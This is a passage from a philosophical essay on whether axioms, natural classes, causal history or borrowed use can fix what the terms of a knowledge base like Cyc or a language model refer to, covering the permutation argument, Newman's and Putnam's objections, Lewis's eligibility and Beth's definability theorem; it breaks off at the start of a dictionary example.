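A small example shows how far axioms can narrow the possible interpretations. Suppose the world contains only an oak, a rose and a rock, and a knowledge base has only the terms "tree" and "plant". An interpretation puts each object under both terms, only "tree", only "plant", or neither, so there are 4³ = 64 interpretations. The table adds one axiom at a time.

| Axiom added | Interpretations left | Calculation |
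|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4³ |
| All trees are plants | 27 | No object can be only a tree, which leaves 3³ |
| There is a tree | 19 | 27 minus the 8 with no tree |
| Some plant is not a tree | 12 | 19 minus the 7 in which every plant is a tree |
| There are exactly one tree and two plants | 6 | 3 choices of tree times 2 choices of the other plant |

So far this supports Armstrong, since four short axioms have excluded 58 of the 64 interpretations. The remaining six are:

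| "Tree" picks out | "Plant" picks out | Neither term picks out |
|---|---|---|
| the oak | the oak and the rose | the rock |
| the oak | the oak and the rock | the rose |
| the rose | the rose and the oak | the rock |
| the rose | the rose and the rock | the oak |
| the rock | the rock and the oak | the rose |
| the rock | the rock and the rose | the oak |

The top row is the intended interpretation, and the other five rearrange the same three objects. In all six, one object is a tree and a plant, another is only a plant, and the third is neither. A sentence that uses only "tree", "plant" and logical vocabulary can describe this pattern, but it cannot specify which object fills which position. Any further axiom in these terms will therefore keep all six interpretations or exclude all six.

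A larger vocabulary does not remedy this. Suppose somebody adds the term "stone", which could pick out any of eight sets of objects, bringing the number of interpretations to 6 × 8 = 48. The axiom "a thing is a stone exactly if it is not a plant" brings the number back to six, but in the row where "plant" picks out the rock and the rose, "stone" picks out the oak. Proper names have the same problem. If someone introduces "Olga" as a name for the oak and adds the axiom "Olga is a tree", the name refers to whichever object "tree" picks out.

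### The permutation argument

The same thing happens in a world of any size and with any set of axioms. A permutation of the things in the world is a rule π that sends each thing to a thing, never sends two to the same one, and leaves none out. Let D be the set of all things and I any interpretation. The permuted interpretation, Iπ, moves whatever each term picks out:

- For a category term P, Iπ(P) is the set of all π(d) for which d is in I(P).
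- For a relation term R, Iπ(R) contains the pair (π(d), π(e)) exactly if I(R) contains (d, e).
- For a name c, Iπ(c) is π(I(c)).

Every sentence of first-order logic has the same truth value under I and under Iπ. The proof starts with the simplest formulas and works up to complex ones. Throughout the proof, a variable that stands for d under I stands for π(d) under Iπ.

The simple formula "x is a tree" is true of d under I exactly when it is true of π(d) under Iπ, by the definition of Iπ. The same reasoning applies to simple formulas with relation terms and names. "x is identical to y" keeps its truth value because π never sends two different things to the same thing.

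The truth value of a formula built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it stays the same if theirs do.

*"Some" and "every".* If d makes a formula true under I, then π(d) makes it true under Iπ. Conversely, anything that makes the formula true under Iπ is π(d) for some d, because π maps something to each thing in the domain, and that d makes the formula true under I. "Every x is F" means the same as "there is no x that is not F", so it needs no separate proof.

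Every first-order sentence consists of these elements, so if I makes all the axioms true, Iπ does too. The argument holds for any number of axioms, even infinitely many or every true sentence in the vocabulary. It also applies to a logic that can generalize about categories and relations, because π maps every category to another category and every relation to another relation.

Every sentence keeps its truth value in the permuted interpretation. Suppose that π swaps one oak with one rock and leaves everything else in place. "Tree" now applies to the rock and to every tree except the oak. If "has leaves" or "stands north of the house" applied to the oak, it now applies to the rock. Nobody can find the error by comparing the sentences with one another, because the same swap reinterprets every term.

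One can count how many interpretations this produces. Some permutations change nothing. If two rocks differ in no respect that the vocabulary covers, swapping them gives the same interpretation again. Such a permutation is an automorphism. If M stands for the set D together with the interpretation I, |Aut(M)| is the number of its automorphisms, including the one that leaves everything in place. With n things, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 permutations. Two of them, π and σ, give the same interpretation exactly if doing π and then undoing σ is an automorphism. Each interpretation therefore comes from |Aut(M)| different permutations, and the number of distinct ones is

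n! / |Aut(M)|.

In the world of three objects, the vocabulary distinguishes all three, so there are 3!/1 = 6 interpretations. A world with 10 trees, 20 other plants and 70 things that are not plants, described only with "tree" and "plant", has 100! permutations. Swapping objects within a group changes nothing, so there are 100!/(10! × 20! × 70!) interpretations, or nearly 10³³. These interpretations remain even if the axioms state the exact size of each group.

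The formula also shows that more detailed axioms can leave more interpretations. Axioms that distinguish more things from one another leave fewer automorphisms, so a larger share of the permutations give a different interpretation. If the knowledge base describes each of the 100 things in a way that fits no other, all 100! permutations give different interpretations. The detailed axioms exclude every other pattern, but there are more ways to place the things within the one that is left. The number of interpretations falls to one only if every permutation is an automorphism. Each category term would then apply to everything or to nothing, so none could distinguish trees from other things.

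The result also implies that no ontology for "tree" can be "perfect" in Guarino's sense. Rocks could not have been trees, so a rearrangement of the objects that puts a rock among the things "tree" picks out turns an intended interpretation into an unintended one that fits the same axioms. In other cases, rearranging the objects is harmless. If any block could be above any other, for example, swapping two blocks turns one possible arrangement into another, so an intended interpretation remains an intended one.

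### Newman and Putnam

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades before anyone built a knowledge base. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell developed a theory of what people can learn about the physical world from perception. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, say the book is best known for its theory that perceptions are effects of things outside the mind. According to Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Russell held that physics must confine itself to the world's structure. On this view, a physicist can know the pattern of relations between things, but not what those relations are in themselves.

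The mathematician Max Newman replied that this leaves almost nothing to know. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) relies on a simple theorem that the members of any collection stand in relations with any given structure, provided the collection has the right number of members. To prove it, one pairs the members one to one with those of another collection that has the structure, and counts two members as related exactly when their partners are. For example, if a railway network has 50 stations, any 50 spoons stand in a relation with exactly the pattern of its lines. One labels each spoon with a different station and counts two spoons as related if a line joins their stations.

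The claim that the world contains relations with a given structure establishes only how many things the world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the objection that the rest of the claim follows from logic, so only the number of things is left to discover by observation. But physicists plainly discover more than how many things there are.

The natural answer is that the relation between the spoons is made up, whereas physics is about real relations. Newman considered this answer and argued that Russell would have to fall back on distinguishing important relations from trivial ones, which is much harder to defend. Russell responded in a letter of 24 April 1928, which commentators have usually taken as a concession. Landini disputes this reading, arguing that the published text is missing a crucial "not" and that restoring it changes what the letter says about how Russell saw the challenge.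 The theorem is correct on either reading.

Newman's objection applies to a knowledge base if only the axioms give its terms their meaning. "All trees are plants, and there are exactly one tree and two plants" then means only that there are two categories, one inside the other, with one and two members. This is true of any three things, such as three spoons. The permutation argument shows that we can rearrange the things the knowledge base was meant to describe and keep the axioms true. Newman's theorem adds that we can replace them with entirely different things, as long as there are equally many.

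The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a still broader conclusion in his model-theoretic argument. He argued that if a theory is consistent and agrees with everything anyone could observe, some interpretation in the real world will always make it true, as long as the world contains a suitable number of things. This contradicts the intuition that such a theory might still be false.

The argument starts from a standard result of logic, that every consistent first-order theory is true under some interpretation in some collection of objects. If that collection is infinite, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem provides interpretations in larger infinite collections, so one can choose a collection that matches the world in size. Following Newman, one then pairs its objects one to one with the things in the world and transfers the interpretation to them, leaving what people have observed unchanged. Putnam concluded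 that if only the theory and the observations determine what the theory's terms refer to, the idea that this ideal theory is false makes no sense.

Requiring a term to pick out the right things in every possible state of the world, as with Guarino's relations, doesn't avoid this problem, because Putnam also proved a theorem for that case. One can choose a separate permutation for each state, for example by leaving everything in place in the actual world but swapping one tree with one rock in some other state. The proof above applies to each state separately, so every ordinary sentence keeps its truth value in all of them. But "tree" has changed its meaning, because it now picks out a rock in one state.

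### What the argument assumes

The permutation argument is a mathematical proof, so its conclusion is as certain as its assumptions. If an interpretation needs only to make the axioms true, then no set of axioms, however large or carefully chosen, can determine what a term refers to, except for terms like "thing" that do not distinguish between objects. This is a separate reason to conclude that Harnad's dictionary learner, who has only the dictionary, cannot work out what its words refer to.

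But one could reject either of two assumptions. The first is that a category term can pick out any collection of things. "Tree" could then stand for all the trees except one oak, plus a rock on the other side of the world. Newman defended this assumption when he questioned the difference between real and made-up relations. Many of Putnam's critics reject it because they think that something besides the truth of the theory, such as causal contact, limits what a word can mean. Armstrong's wording suggests that he had a similar limit in mind. He wrote of structures "in the real world" that fit the axioms, and his example of an unintended reading, a woman who hates surprises, is an ordinary situation that people have words for, as is the dam. Axioms can exclude readings like these one by one, and a large knowledge base may exclude many of them.

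The argument also assumes that every term can be reinterpreted. Armstrong explicitly gave his AI system "some symbol grounding", which rules out any permutation that changes what a grounded term refers to. In the world of three objects, if perception ties "tree" to the oak, only two of the six interpretations remain, and they differ on whether the other plant is the rose or the rock.

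## What besides logical structure could fix reference

The permutation argument assumes that a category term can refer to any collection of things, however odd. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), thought this assumption was mistaken. He found Putnam's conclusion incredible. He held that a theory could fit every observation and still be false, and inferred that something besides the truth of people's sentences must limit what their words refer to, whether or not anyone can find out what it is.

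Lewis accepted that descriptions can introduce a few new words. A detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" committed certain murders gives the name to whoever committed them. He can introduce two names together by describing what Jack did, what Jill did and how the two are related. The description doesn't have to be exactly right, because the name can go to whoever comes closest to fitting it. This tolerance would help with common-sense axioms, most of which have exceptions. But the method relies on the detective's other words already referring to things. If someone tries to introduce a whole vocabulary this way, almost any consistent theory comes out true in almost any world. Armstrong's grounded terms play the same role as the detective's other words, so his proposal could work on Lewis's view, but it depends on whatever gave those terms their reference.

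### Natural classes

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. Most of the objects and classes that someone could define are arbitrary, such as his example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A small minority have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. Developing a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, Lewis held that these are better candidates for reference than the rest.

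In the world of three objects, the axioms required exactly two plants and exactly one tree, which had to be a plant, and six interpretations satisfied them. Suppose that only three classes are eligible: {oak}, {oak, rose} and {rock}. "Plant" must refer to a class with two members, and {oak, rose} is the only eligible one. "Tree" must refer to a class whose single member is a plant, and {oak} is the only eligible one, so only the intended interpretation remains.

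This success depends on leaving {rose} off the list. Roses seem to have as much in common with one another as oaks do, and if {rose} is eligible too, "tree" can pick out the rose again. Eligibility excludes classes that mix roses with rocks, but it doesn't stop one natural class from taking another's place in the same logical structure. Adding an axiom that the tree is taller than the other plant wouldn't prevent this, because "taller" could pick out the relation of being shorter, which is just as natural, and "tree" could still pick out the rose.

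Lewis treated eligibility as a matter of degree. He ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, and both above the class of green things. He ranked "grue" things, a class philosophers invented that covers green things examined before some date and blue things otherwise, lower still but far above a random assortment. In his view, the correct interpretation best balances choosing natural classes against making the theory true, so a term can pick out a fairly unnatural class if enough of what people say requires it. The balance is vague, and Lewis accepted that some terms would have more than one close candidate.

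The weak point is the ranking, which Lewis took from physics. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones, such as mass and charge, and other classes rank lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to those properties. Cats and puddles need long chains, but arbitrary classes need much longer ones. Nobody has written out a definition of a cat in terms of mass and charge, so we have to take these comparisons on trust. Matej Drobňák argues that they work properly only if the definitions of all the candidates start from the same fundamental properties. The comparisons are even harder for many of Cyc's terms, such as "wedding" or "insider trading", because their physical definitions would be enormous and it is far from obvious that every strange rival would need a longer one.

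Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover elite properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them. Bas van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, an article that shares its main title with Lewis's, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it treats classes as real and divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Lewis's solution therefore depends on a substantial claim about the world, which a person can reasonably reject.

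### Whether an AI system would favour the same classes

If Lewis was right, an AI system's terms can refer to natural classes even if the system doesn't know which classes are natural, because naturalness is a feature of the world that limits what anyone's words refer to, including the system's. But a system that sorts things differently from people could still misapply those words constantly. To rely on it, people need it to favour the same classes as they do, and Lewis's theory doesn't guarantee that.

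One reason for optimism is that people and machines learn about the same world. If natural classes help with prediction, a good learner should tend to find them, and there is some evidence that separately trained systems arrive at similar concepts. Yet the classes most useful for one purpose need not be the ones people have words for. Palms are more closely related to grasses than to oaks, so a system that learned about plants from their genomes might well group palms with grasses. Its classes would be at least as natural as "tree", but they wouldn't match what a gardener means by the word.

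Another possibility is that eligibility depends partly on who is speaking. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* discusses this as "parochial eligibility". On this view, "tree" refers to trees partly because trees matter to people, so it is unclear whose standards would apply to a machine. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar worry in their blog post, that an AI system's training differs so much from human learning that its internal states may represent something "alien". The system may track features that help it predict text or earn rewards but don't match how people divide up the world, even though people wrote its training data.

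### Causal history

In the 1970s, Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke developed a different account, on which a word's history largely determines its reference. In Kripke's picture, somebody names a thing in an initial baptism, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a student whose only information about the mathematician Peano comes from reading one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so the information fits him instead. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

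This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view that a person with only false ideas about beavers has no beliefs about beavers. It also counts against the hope that better descriptions secure reference.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people on each planet have been talking about. *External Reference and Residual Magic* summarizes Putnam's conclusion as the view that no internal configuration of a system, computational or neural, can capture what its words refer to. If each planet had a copy of the same knowledge base, "water" would still refer to a different liquid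 in each copy.

Every use of a word has many causes. When a parent points at an oak and says "tree", the causes of what the child sees include the oak, the side of the trunk facing the child and the light the oak reflects. The oak also belongs to many classes, such as oaks, trees, plants and tall green things. The word's causal history connects it to all of these, so something else has to determine which one it refers to.

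Coelho Mollo and Millière note that causal links are too common to create meaning on their own. Smoke carries information about fire, for example, but doesn't represent anything. They therefore also require a history of selection. Certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and they make an error when they respond while no edge is present. A history of selection can thus explain how a representation can be wrong, which a causal link alone can't.

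Selection still leaves some ambiguity. In the town where every tall green object is a tree, training would reward a robot equally for detecting trees and for detecting tall green objects. Lewis's natural classes could help, since trees have more in common than tall green objects do. Lewis thought that causal theories work often but not always, and that descriptions must also help fix reference.

### "Just more theory"

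Putnam's general answer to proposals of this kind was that they are "just more theory". Suppose somebody adds a causal theory to what people already believe, including the sentence "'tree' refers to the things that cause people to say 'tree'". The words "refers" and "cause" need interpreting like any others, and a permuted interpretation can make the new sentence true along with the rest of what people believe. As far as Lewis could tell, Putnam still regarded the causal account as good theory. He denied only that it could answer his argument about reference.

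Lewis replied that this objection confuses a constraint with a description of it. The causal theorist requires that trees actually stand in the right causal relation to the word "tree", not just that an interpretation make the sentence about causes true. Whether trees stand in that relation doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "cause".

Lewis granted that Putnam's side could always win the debate, because any answer consists of words and a sceptic can ask what those words refer to. He thought this showed only that the rules of debate favour sceptics. He took more seriously the idea that people fix reference by deciding how to use their words. If nothing else fixed reference, every constraint would be one more thing that people say or think, and Putnam would be right. Lewis concluded that what people say and think doesn't settle what they refer to, or even how reference gets settled.

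The reply seems right, though it doesn't show which constraint fixes reference. It implies that an engineer who adds an axiom to a knowledge base saying that the constant `Dog` refers to the animals that led people to create the constant doesn't thereby create that causal link. The axiom is correct only if the link already exists.

### Borrowed reference

Some words refer because their users rely on other people. Putnam pointed out that many speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they mean whatever experts mean by it. The terms of a knowledge base may refer in a similar way. Somebody at Cycorp created `Dog` to stand for dogs, and that person's English word "dog" had long been used for dogs.

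The designers of the Web argued over a version of this idea. A URI, or Uniform Resource Identifier, is a string of characters like a web address. The Semantic Web was a plan for formal statements that programs could combine across websites, and its URIs could stand for anything, including a person or a building. In a mailing-list discussion in June 2007, the Web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, insisted that one URI could not identify both a document and a person. By "identify" he meant "denote", in the strict sense used in logic. When another participant asked where denotations come from, he answered that every URI, unlike a word, has an owner. The owner tries to publish enough information for others to use the URI without ambiguity in practice.

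Patrick Hayes, who had once hoped that dense axioms would give terms their meaning, distinguished access from reference in the slides for his talk *In Defense of Ambiguity*. A browser can use a URI to fetch a web page, but it can't fetch the Eiffel Tower. People can fix a name's reference by pointing only if the thing is accessible. For everything else they need descriptions, which Hayes considered inherently ambiguous.

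In a paper on the same theme, Hayes and Halpin add that drawing more distinctions often increases ambiguity. For example, once an ontology separates the Eiffel Tower as a structure from the Eiffel Tower as a business, an identifier that caused no trouble before could refer to either. They also reject the appeals others had made to Kripke in support of unique identification. *Summary of IRW Workshop*, a report on a 2006 meeting, compares Berners-Lee's view that owners dictate meaning with the ideas of Russell and Kripke.

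David Booth, commenting on the paper in 2008, divided the process into a first step from a URI to a set of assertions and a second step from those assertions to an interpretation. The Web's architecture can specify the first step, but it can't guarantee the second, in which a person may take the URI to refer to the Eiffel Tower itself.

Hayes and Halpin were right that a published description won't single out the tower for a program that has only that description. But Luke shows that a speaker can refer to Peano without a description that singles him out, so an ambiguous description doesn't prove that the reference is ambiguous. Berners-Lee could reasonably say that the owner's use settles what a URI stands for. *Identity, Reference, and the Web*, a talk by Halpin, quotes Berners-Lee's remark that "we are philosophical engineers", who build a world instead of analyzing one. But engineers'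 agreement on who owns an identifier doesn't control what a program does with that identifier.

The same limit applies to borrowed reference in general. Suppose a man who can't tell elms from beeches has to fell the elms in a wood where the two are equally common. If he guesses at each tree, he will be wrong about half the time, even though his word "elm" refers to elms throughout. Borrowing explains what his word refers to, but gives us no reason to trust him to identify elms. He would do better if he asked a forester whenever he was unsure. Similarly, a machine that consults people when it is unsure has an advantage over one that only gets its words from them.

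If borrowing is enough to fix reference, the size of a knowledge base also doesn't affect whether its terms refer. Luke needed only one sentence, and it was false. Likewise, the first axiom about trees would already give "tree" its reference, and a million more could only improve how the system uses the word.

### Whether outside help counts as cheating

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a strict test for solutions to the problem, which they called the "zero semantical commitment condition." It rules out any solution that assumes meanings instead of explaining where they come from. They applied the test to eight strategies from fifteen years of research, and according to the paper's abstract, all eight failed. Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution in a later article.

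A hand-written knowledge base fails this test because the people who write it rely on meanings they already have when they choose the categories, name them and decide which sentences are true. Borrowed reference fails for the same reason.

The condition may be too strict for any solution to meet. Vincent Müller argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that none can, including the one Taddeo and Floridi proposed. He suggests rethinking what the problem is and what part a system's goals play in it. He also imagines AI researchers responding to the whole debate with "We couldn't care less and we are doing just fine."

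Taddeo and Floridi required that a system be given no meanings in advance, because they wanted to explain how meaning could arise where there was none. An engineer who wants a robot to water trees doesn't need to meet that condition and can use any meanings that are available. If the robot learns to recognize trees from thousands of photographs labeled "tree", it doesn't matter that the labelers already knew the word. The condition is still useful for checking what a system can do alone, for example after an engineer has copied Cyc's rules without the people who review them.

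### The dispute over language models

Language models have made borrowed reference a practical question because they learn from text that people wrote. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

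Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who message each other by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering both people itself. They expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their retelling, the castaways might never notice that the octopus is answering, but its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own.

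Mandelkern and Linzen point out that learning what a word refers to differs from using a word that refers. They contrast Luke with ants whose tracks happen to spell out his sentence about Peano. The ants' tracks refer to nobody, because no history connects them to Peano. A language model's training text does have such a history, whether or not the model can discover it. So does the octopus's word "coconut", which it took from people who had seen coconuts.

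Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, and that may be part of why the example is persuasive.

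For Mandelkern and Linzen, the central question is whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers. Membership might require drawing suitable inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models are good at connecting words with words, and a knowledge base could supply more such connections. Membership might also require an intention to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reject any version of this requirement that demands explicit thoughts about reference, since children refer to things without having such thoughts. They leave open whether a model can have a simpler, implicit intention.

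*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this point by citing Kripke's requirement that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to defer to the people it came from. If models have no intentions, they can't meet this requirement, even if their training text has the right causal history. So the causal theory alone doesn't settle whether models can refer, and the dispute becomes whether a machine can intend anything.

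*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that a model resembles a library, whose texts have meaning because of the people who wrote them. New names pose a problem for this view because a model that coins a name can't have borrowed its reference. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald hold that models are not members of the community but their words can still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

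More recent work is similarly divided. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes Koch's (2025) argument that proper names and some other terms in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data. It objects that such accounts, which explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, leave something underdescribed. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. It argues that people have already grounded the words in the training text, and that models add nothing to that grounding but can lose some of it by making things up.

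Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim, about a model's internal states as well as its words. They require that a state have a causal link to the world, which may run through human writers, and that training selected the state because it carried information about the world. They think fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, can meet the second requirement when it rewards accurate answers. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text is sometimes enough. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

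They deny that cameras or recordings of human experience would be enough to fix reference. In their thought experiment, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, but it would still be learning from data about other people's contact with the world.

Cojocariu replied in 2026 that the problem remains unsolved. A commenter on the blog post raised the more specific difficulty that a simple industrial controller also has internal states that people tuned to guide successful behaviour. He noted that a human judges the success in both cases. This matters for fine-tuning, because rewarding accuracy in practice often means rewarding what a person accepts as accurate.

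The selection requirement is even harder to meet for a system that learns only from axioms. Training it to predict Cyc's sentences would favour internal states that track what Cyc's writers put down. Those states would often carry information about trees, since the writers knew a good deal about them. But wherever the writers were wrong about trees, training would favour states that matched the mistake rather than the trees.

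## How many terms must be tied to the world before the rest are fixed

Suppose perception or borrowed use has already settled what "tree" and a few hundred other words refer to, as Armstrong's proposal allows. This leaves open how far axioms can fix what the remaining terms refer to, a question that has an exact answer for first-order logic.

### Beth's theorem and Padoa's method

The logician Evert Willem Beth showed in 1953 that, once some terms are grounded, a set of axioms fixes another term exactly when the axioms imply a definition of it that uses only the grounded terms and logical vocabulary.

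A definition in this sense is a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells. Someone who knows where everyone was born and how far the sound carries can tell who is a Cockney and who is not.

In symbols, let T be the axioms, G the grounded terms and P a further category term. T fixes P if any two interpretations that make T true, cover the same things and agree on every term in G also agree on P. T implies an explicit definition of P if there is a formula φ(x), with no terms outside G except logical ones, such that T implies

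∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

A definition fixes a term because two interpretations that agree on G must agree on which things satisfy φ, and so on P. Beth also proved the more surprising converse, that whenever axioms jointly fix a term, even if there are thousands of them, a definition of the term follows from them.

The usual proof uses a copy of the axioms in which a new term P′ replaces P. If T fixes P, then T and its copy together imply that whatever is P is also P′. William Craig's interpolation theorem then gives a formula φ(x) that contains only the terms shared by T and its copy, which are the terms in G. T implies P(x) → φ(x), and the copy implies φ(x) → P′(x). Replacing P′ with P turns the copy back into T, so T also implies φ(x) → P(x). Together, the two implications from T define P(x) as φ(x).

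In 1900, the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa proposed a method for showing that axioms do not fix a term. The method is to find two interpretations that make all the axioms true and agree on every grounded term but differ on the term in question. Beth's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists whenever no definition of the term follows from the axioms.

### Plants and shrubs

In the world of three objects, tying "tree" to the oak left two interpretations: the plants are either the oak and the rose or the oak and the rock. These two interpretations form the kind of pair Padoa required. "All trees are plants" makes being a tree sufficient for being a plant, but not necessary, so it doesn't define "plant". The other axioms don't define it either. Using only "tree" and logical vocabulary, a formula can pick out the oak, everything except the oak, everything, or nothing. None of these classes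 consists of the oak and one other object.

Now suppose that someone also ties "plant" to the oak and the rose, and adds a third term with the axiom

∀x (Shrub(x) ↔ (Plant(x) ∧ ¬Tree(x))).

With ↔, the axiom defines a shrub as a plant that is not a tree, so "shrub" can only pick out the rose. With →, the axiom still requires every shrub to be a plant that is not a tree, but "shrub" could pick out either the rose or nothing. The difference grows with the size of the world. In the earlier example with 10 trees, 20 other plants and 70 other things, the definition leaves one possible class for "shrub", while the one-way rule leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

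The definition can follow from several axioms together instead of being written as a single sentence. In the small world, adding "there is a shrub" to the one-way rule is enough, because the axioms about numbers leave only one plant that is not a tree. In the larger world, the same addition excludes only one of the million or so classes.

The theorem covers every world in which the axioms hold. In a particular world, axioms can also fix a term because of what that world happens to contain. If a greenhouse contained only trees, "all trees are plants" would force "plant" to apply to everything in it. If someone added a rock, the axiom would no longer fix the term, because it doesn't determine whether "plant" applies to the rock.

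Lewis's natural classes offer another way to fix a term without defining it. Beth's theorem and the permutation argument both allow a category term to pick out any class. But if the class of the oak and the rock is too odd for "plant" to refer to, tying "tree" to the oak leaves only the intended interpretation. Grounding and naturalness each failed alone but succeed together here, which is encouraging for Armstrong. However, in a world that also contains dogs, "all trees are plants" would still be true if "plant" meant "living thing", which is at least as natural a class. Excluding that reading takes another axiom, such as "no dog is a plant", and a grounded term for dogs. Natural classes leave fewer rival interpretations for axioms to exclude, but it is hard to know when none are left.

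Definitions also pass on mistakes. If a robot's term "tree" leaves out palms, its term "shrub" will include them.

### How much of Cyc consists of definitions

Beth's theorem implies that if a knowledge base's axioms don't define a term using the other terms, grounding all the others won't fix what it refers to, and it needs grounding of its own. The number of definitions therefore matters, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many of Cyc's rules define terms and how many give only one-way conditions. The available evidence suggests that definitions are a small minority.

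In *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Cox (2005) examined version 1.0 of ResearchCyc, the edition of Cyc that Cycorp gave to researchers. The two most common relations were `isa`, with 234,116 assertions, and `genls`, with 53,956. Neither relation defines a term, since `isa` only classifies a thing and `genls` only puts one collection inside another.

Critics had complained that OpenCyc, the free edition, lacked rules that spell out what its terms mean. Matuszek and colleagues accepted that the complaint had some merit, but replied that much of this knowledge is in what they call definitional assertions, which restrict how people can use a term. But these restrictions give only necessary conditions for a term to apply. For `biologicalMother`, Matuszek and colleagues list assertions that one argument must be an animal, that the other must be a female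 animal, and that nothing is its own biological mother. An animal and its paternal grandmother also meet all three conditions. So even if "animal" and "female animal" are grounded, these assertions don't determine whether `biologicalMother` refers to mothers or paternal grandmothers.

Adding another commonly accepted rule doesn't help either. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) mention that each person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. The same is true of paternal grandmothers, so this rule can't settle which of the two relations "biological mother" refers to. Other assertions in Cyc may exclude the grandmother, for example by connecting the relation to births, but then the reference of "birth" has to be fixed.

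Some entries in Cyc come close to definitions. Cox quotes the entry that translates the English noun "bachelor" as an adult male person whose marital status is single. Cyc's functions for building terms also produce definitions automatically. Matuszek and colleagues describe one that combines "ambassador", "based in" and "Turkey" into a term for all ambassadors to Turkey. If the function and the three terms it combines have their intended meanings, so does the result. Cyc can therefore extend reference to an unlimited number of compound terms, but this doesn't fix what the original terms refer to.

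Cox also looked for connections between concepts that are close in meaning. He took 20 inferences that Stanford's own system had missed, such as the inference that a group holding tourists hostage had kidnapped them. ResearchCyc classified both kidnapping and holding hostages as crimes but had no more specific connection between them. Because Cox chose only cases that another system had missed, they can't show how common such gaps were. But they illustrate that tying one term to the world may do little to fix the meaning of a closely related term.

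Even a two-way rule may fail to fix a term if it allows exceptions, and Lenat wrote in 1995 that most of Cyc's assertions were true only by default. Cycorp's glossary entries *Default true* and *Monotonically true* separate assertions that have exceptions from those that currently have none. An assertion in the second group can still acquire an exception later, unless someone has declared that it never will. Lenat and Marcus thought few truths deserve such a declaration. Their examples are the spelling of "misspell", the sums of integers and the rules of chess, though they note that a chess rule changed in 2014. The rule about mothers must also have exceptions, or an infinite number of people would already have been born.

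The damage exceptions do depends on their number. Suppose the definition of "shrub" holds by default in the world of 100 things. If there is at most one exception, 101 classes are possible, and with at most two, 5,051 are. All of these differ from the intended class by at most two things, which is close enough for many purposes. By contrast, many of the million classes that the one-way rule leaves contain only a few of the 20 shrubs. Loose definitions with few exceptions would therefore serve the proposal fairly well, but Cyc seems to have too few of them.

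Stating the defaults as strict rules moves the problem to another term. Guha (1990), in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, gave their meaning in first-order logic by treating assertions as things that other assertions can describe. The rule about shrubs might then hold for everything "not exceptional", so the axioms would have to fix "exceptional" in order to fix "shrub".

Cyc had 250,000 terms in the mid-2000s. If one in ten had a strict definition, a figure used here only for illustration, at least 225,000 would need grounding by other means. At any similar rate, grounding the terms without strict definitions would be most of the work.

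### How few words can define a dictionary

The answer is much more hopeful for dictionaries, because they are meant to define every word. Harnad and his colleagues worked out how many words a person would need to know already to learn the rest by looking them up. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2014) reports the results for four English dictionaries.

They turned each dictionary into a graph by drawing an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. Someone can learn a word from a starting set if every word in its definition is in the set or is learnable from it. A starting set that makes the whole dictionary learnable is a grounding set. An invented dictionary with five entries shows how this works:

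| Word | Definition |
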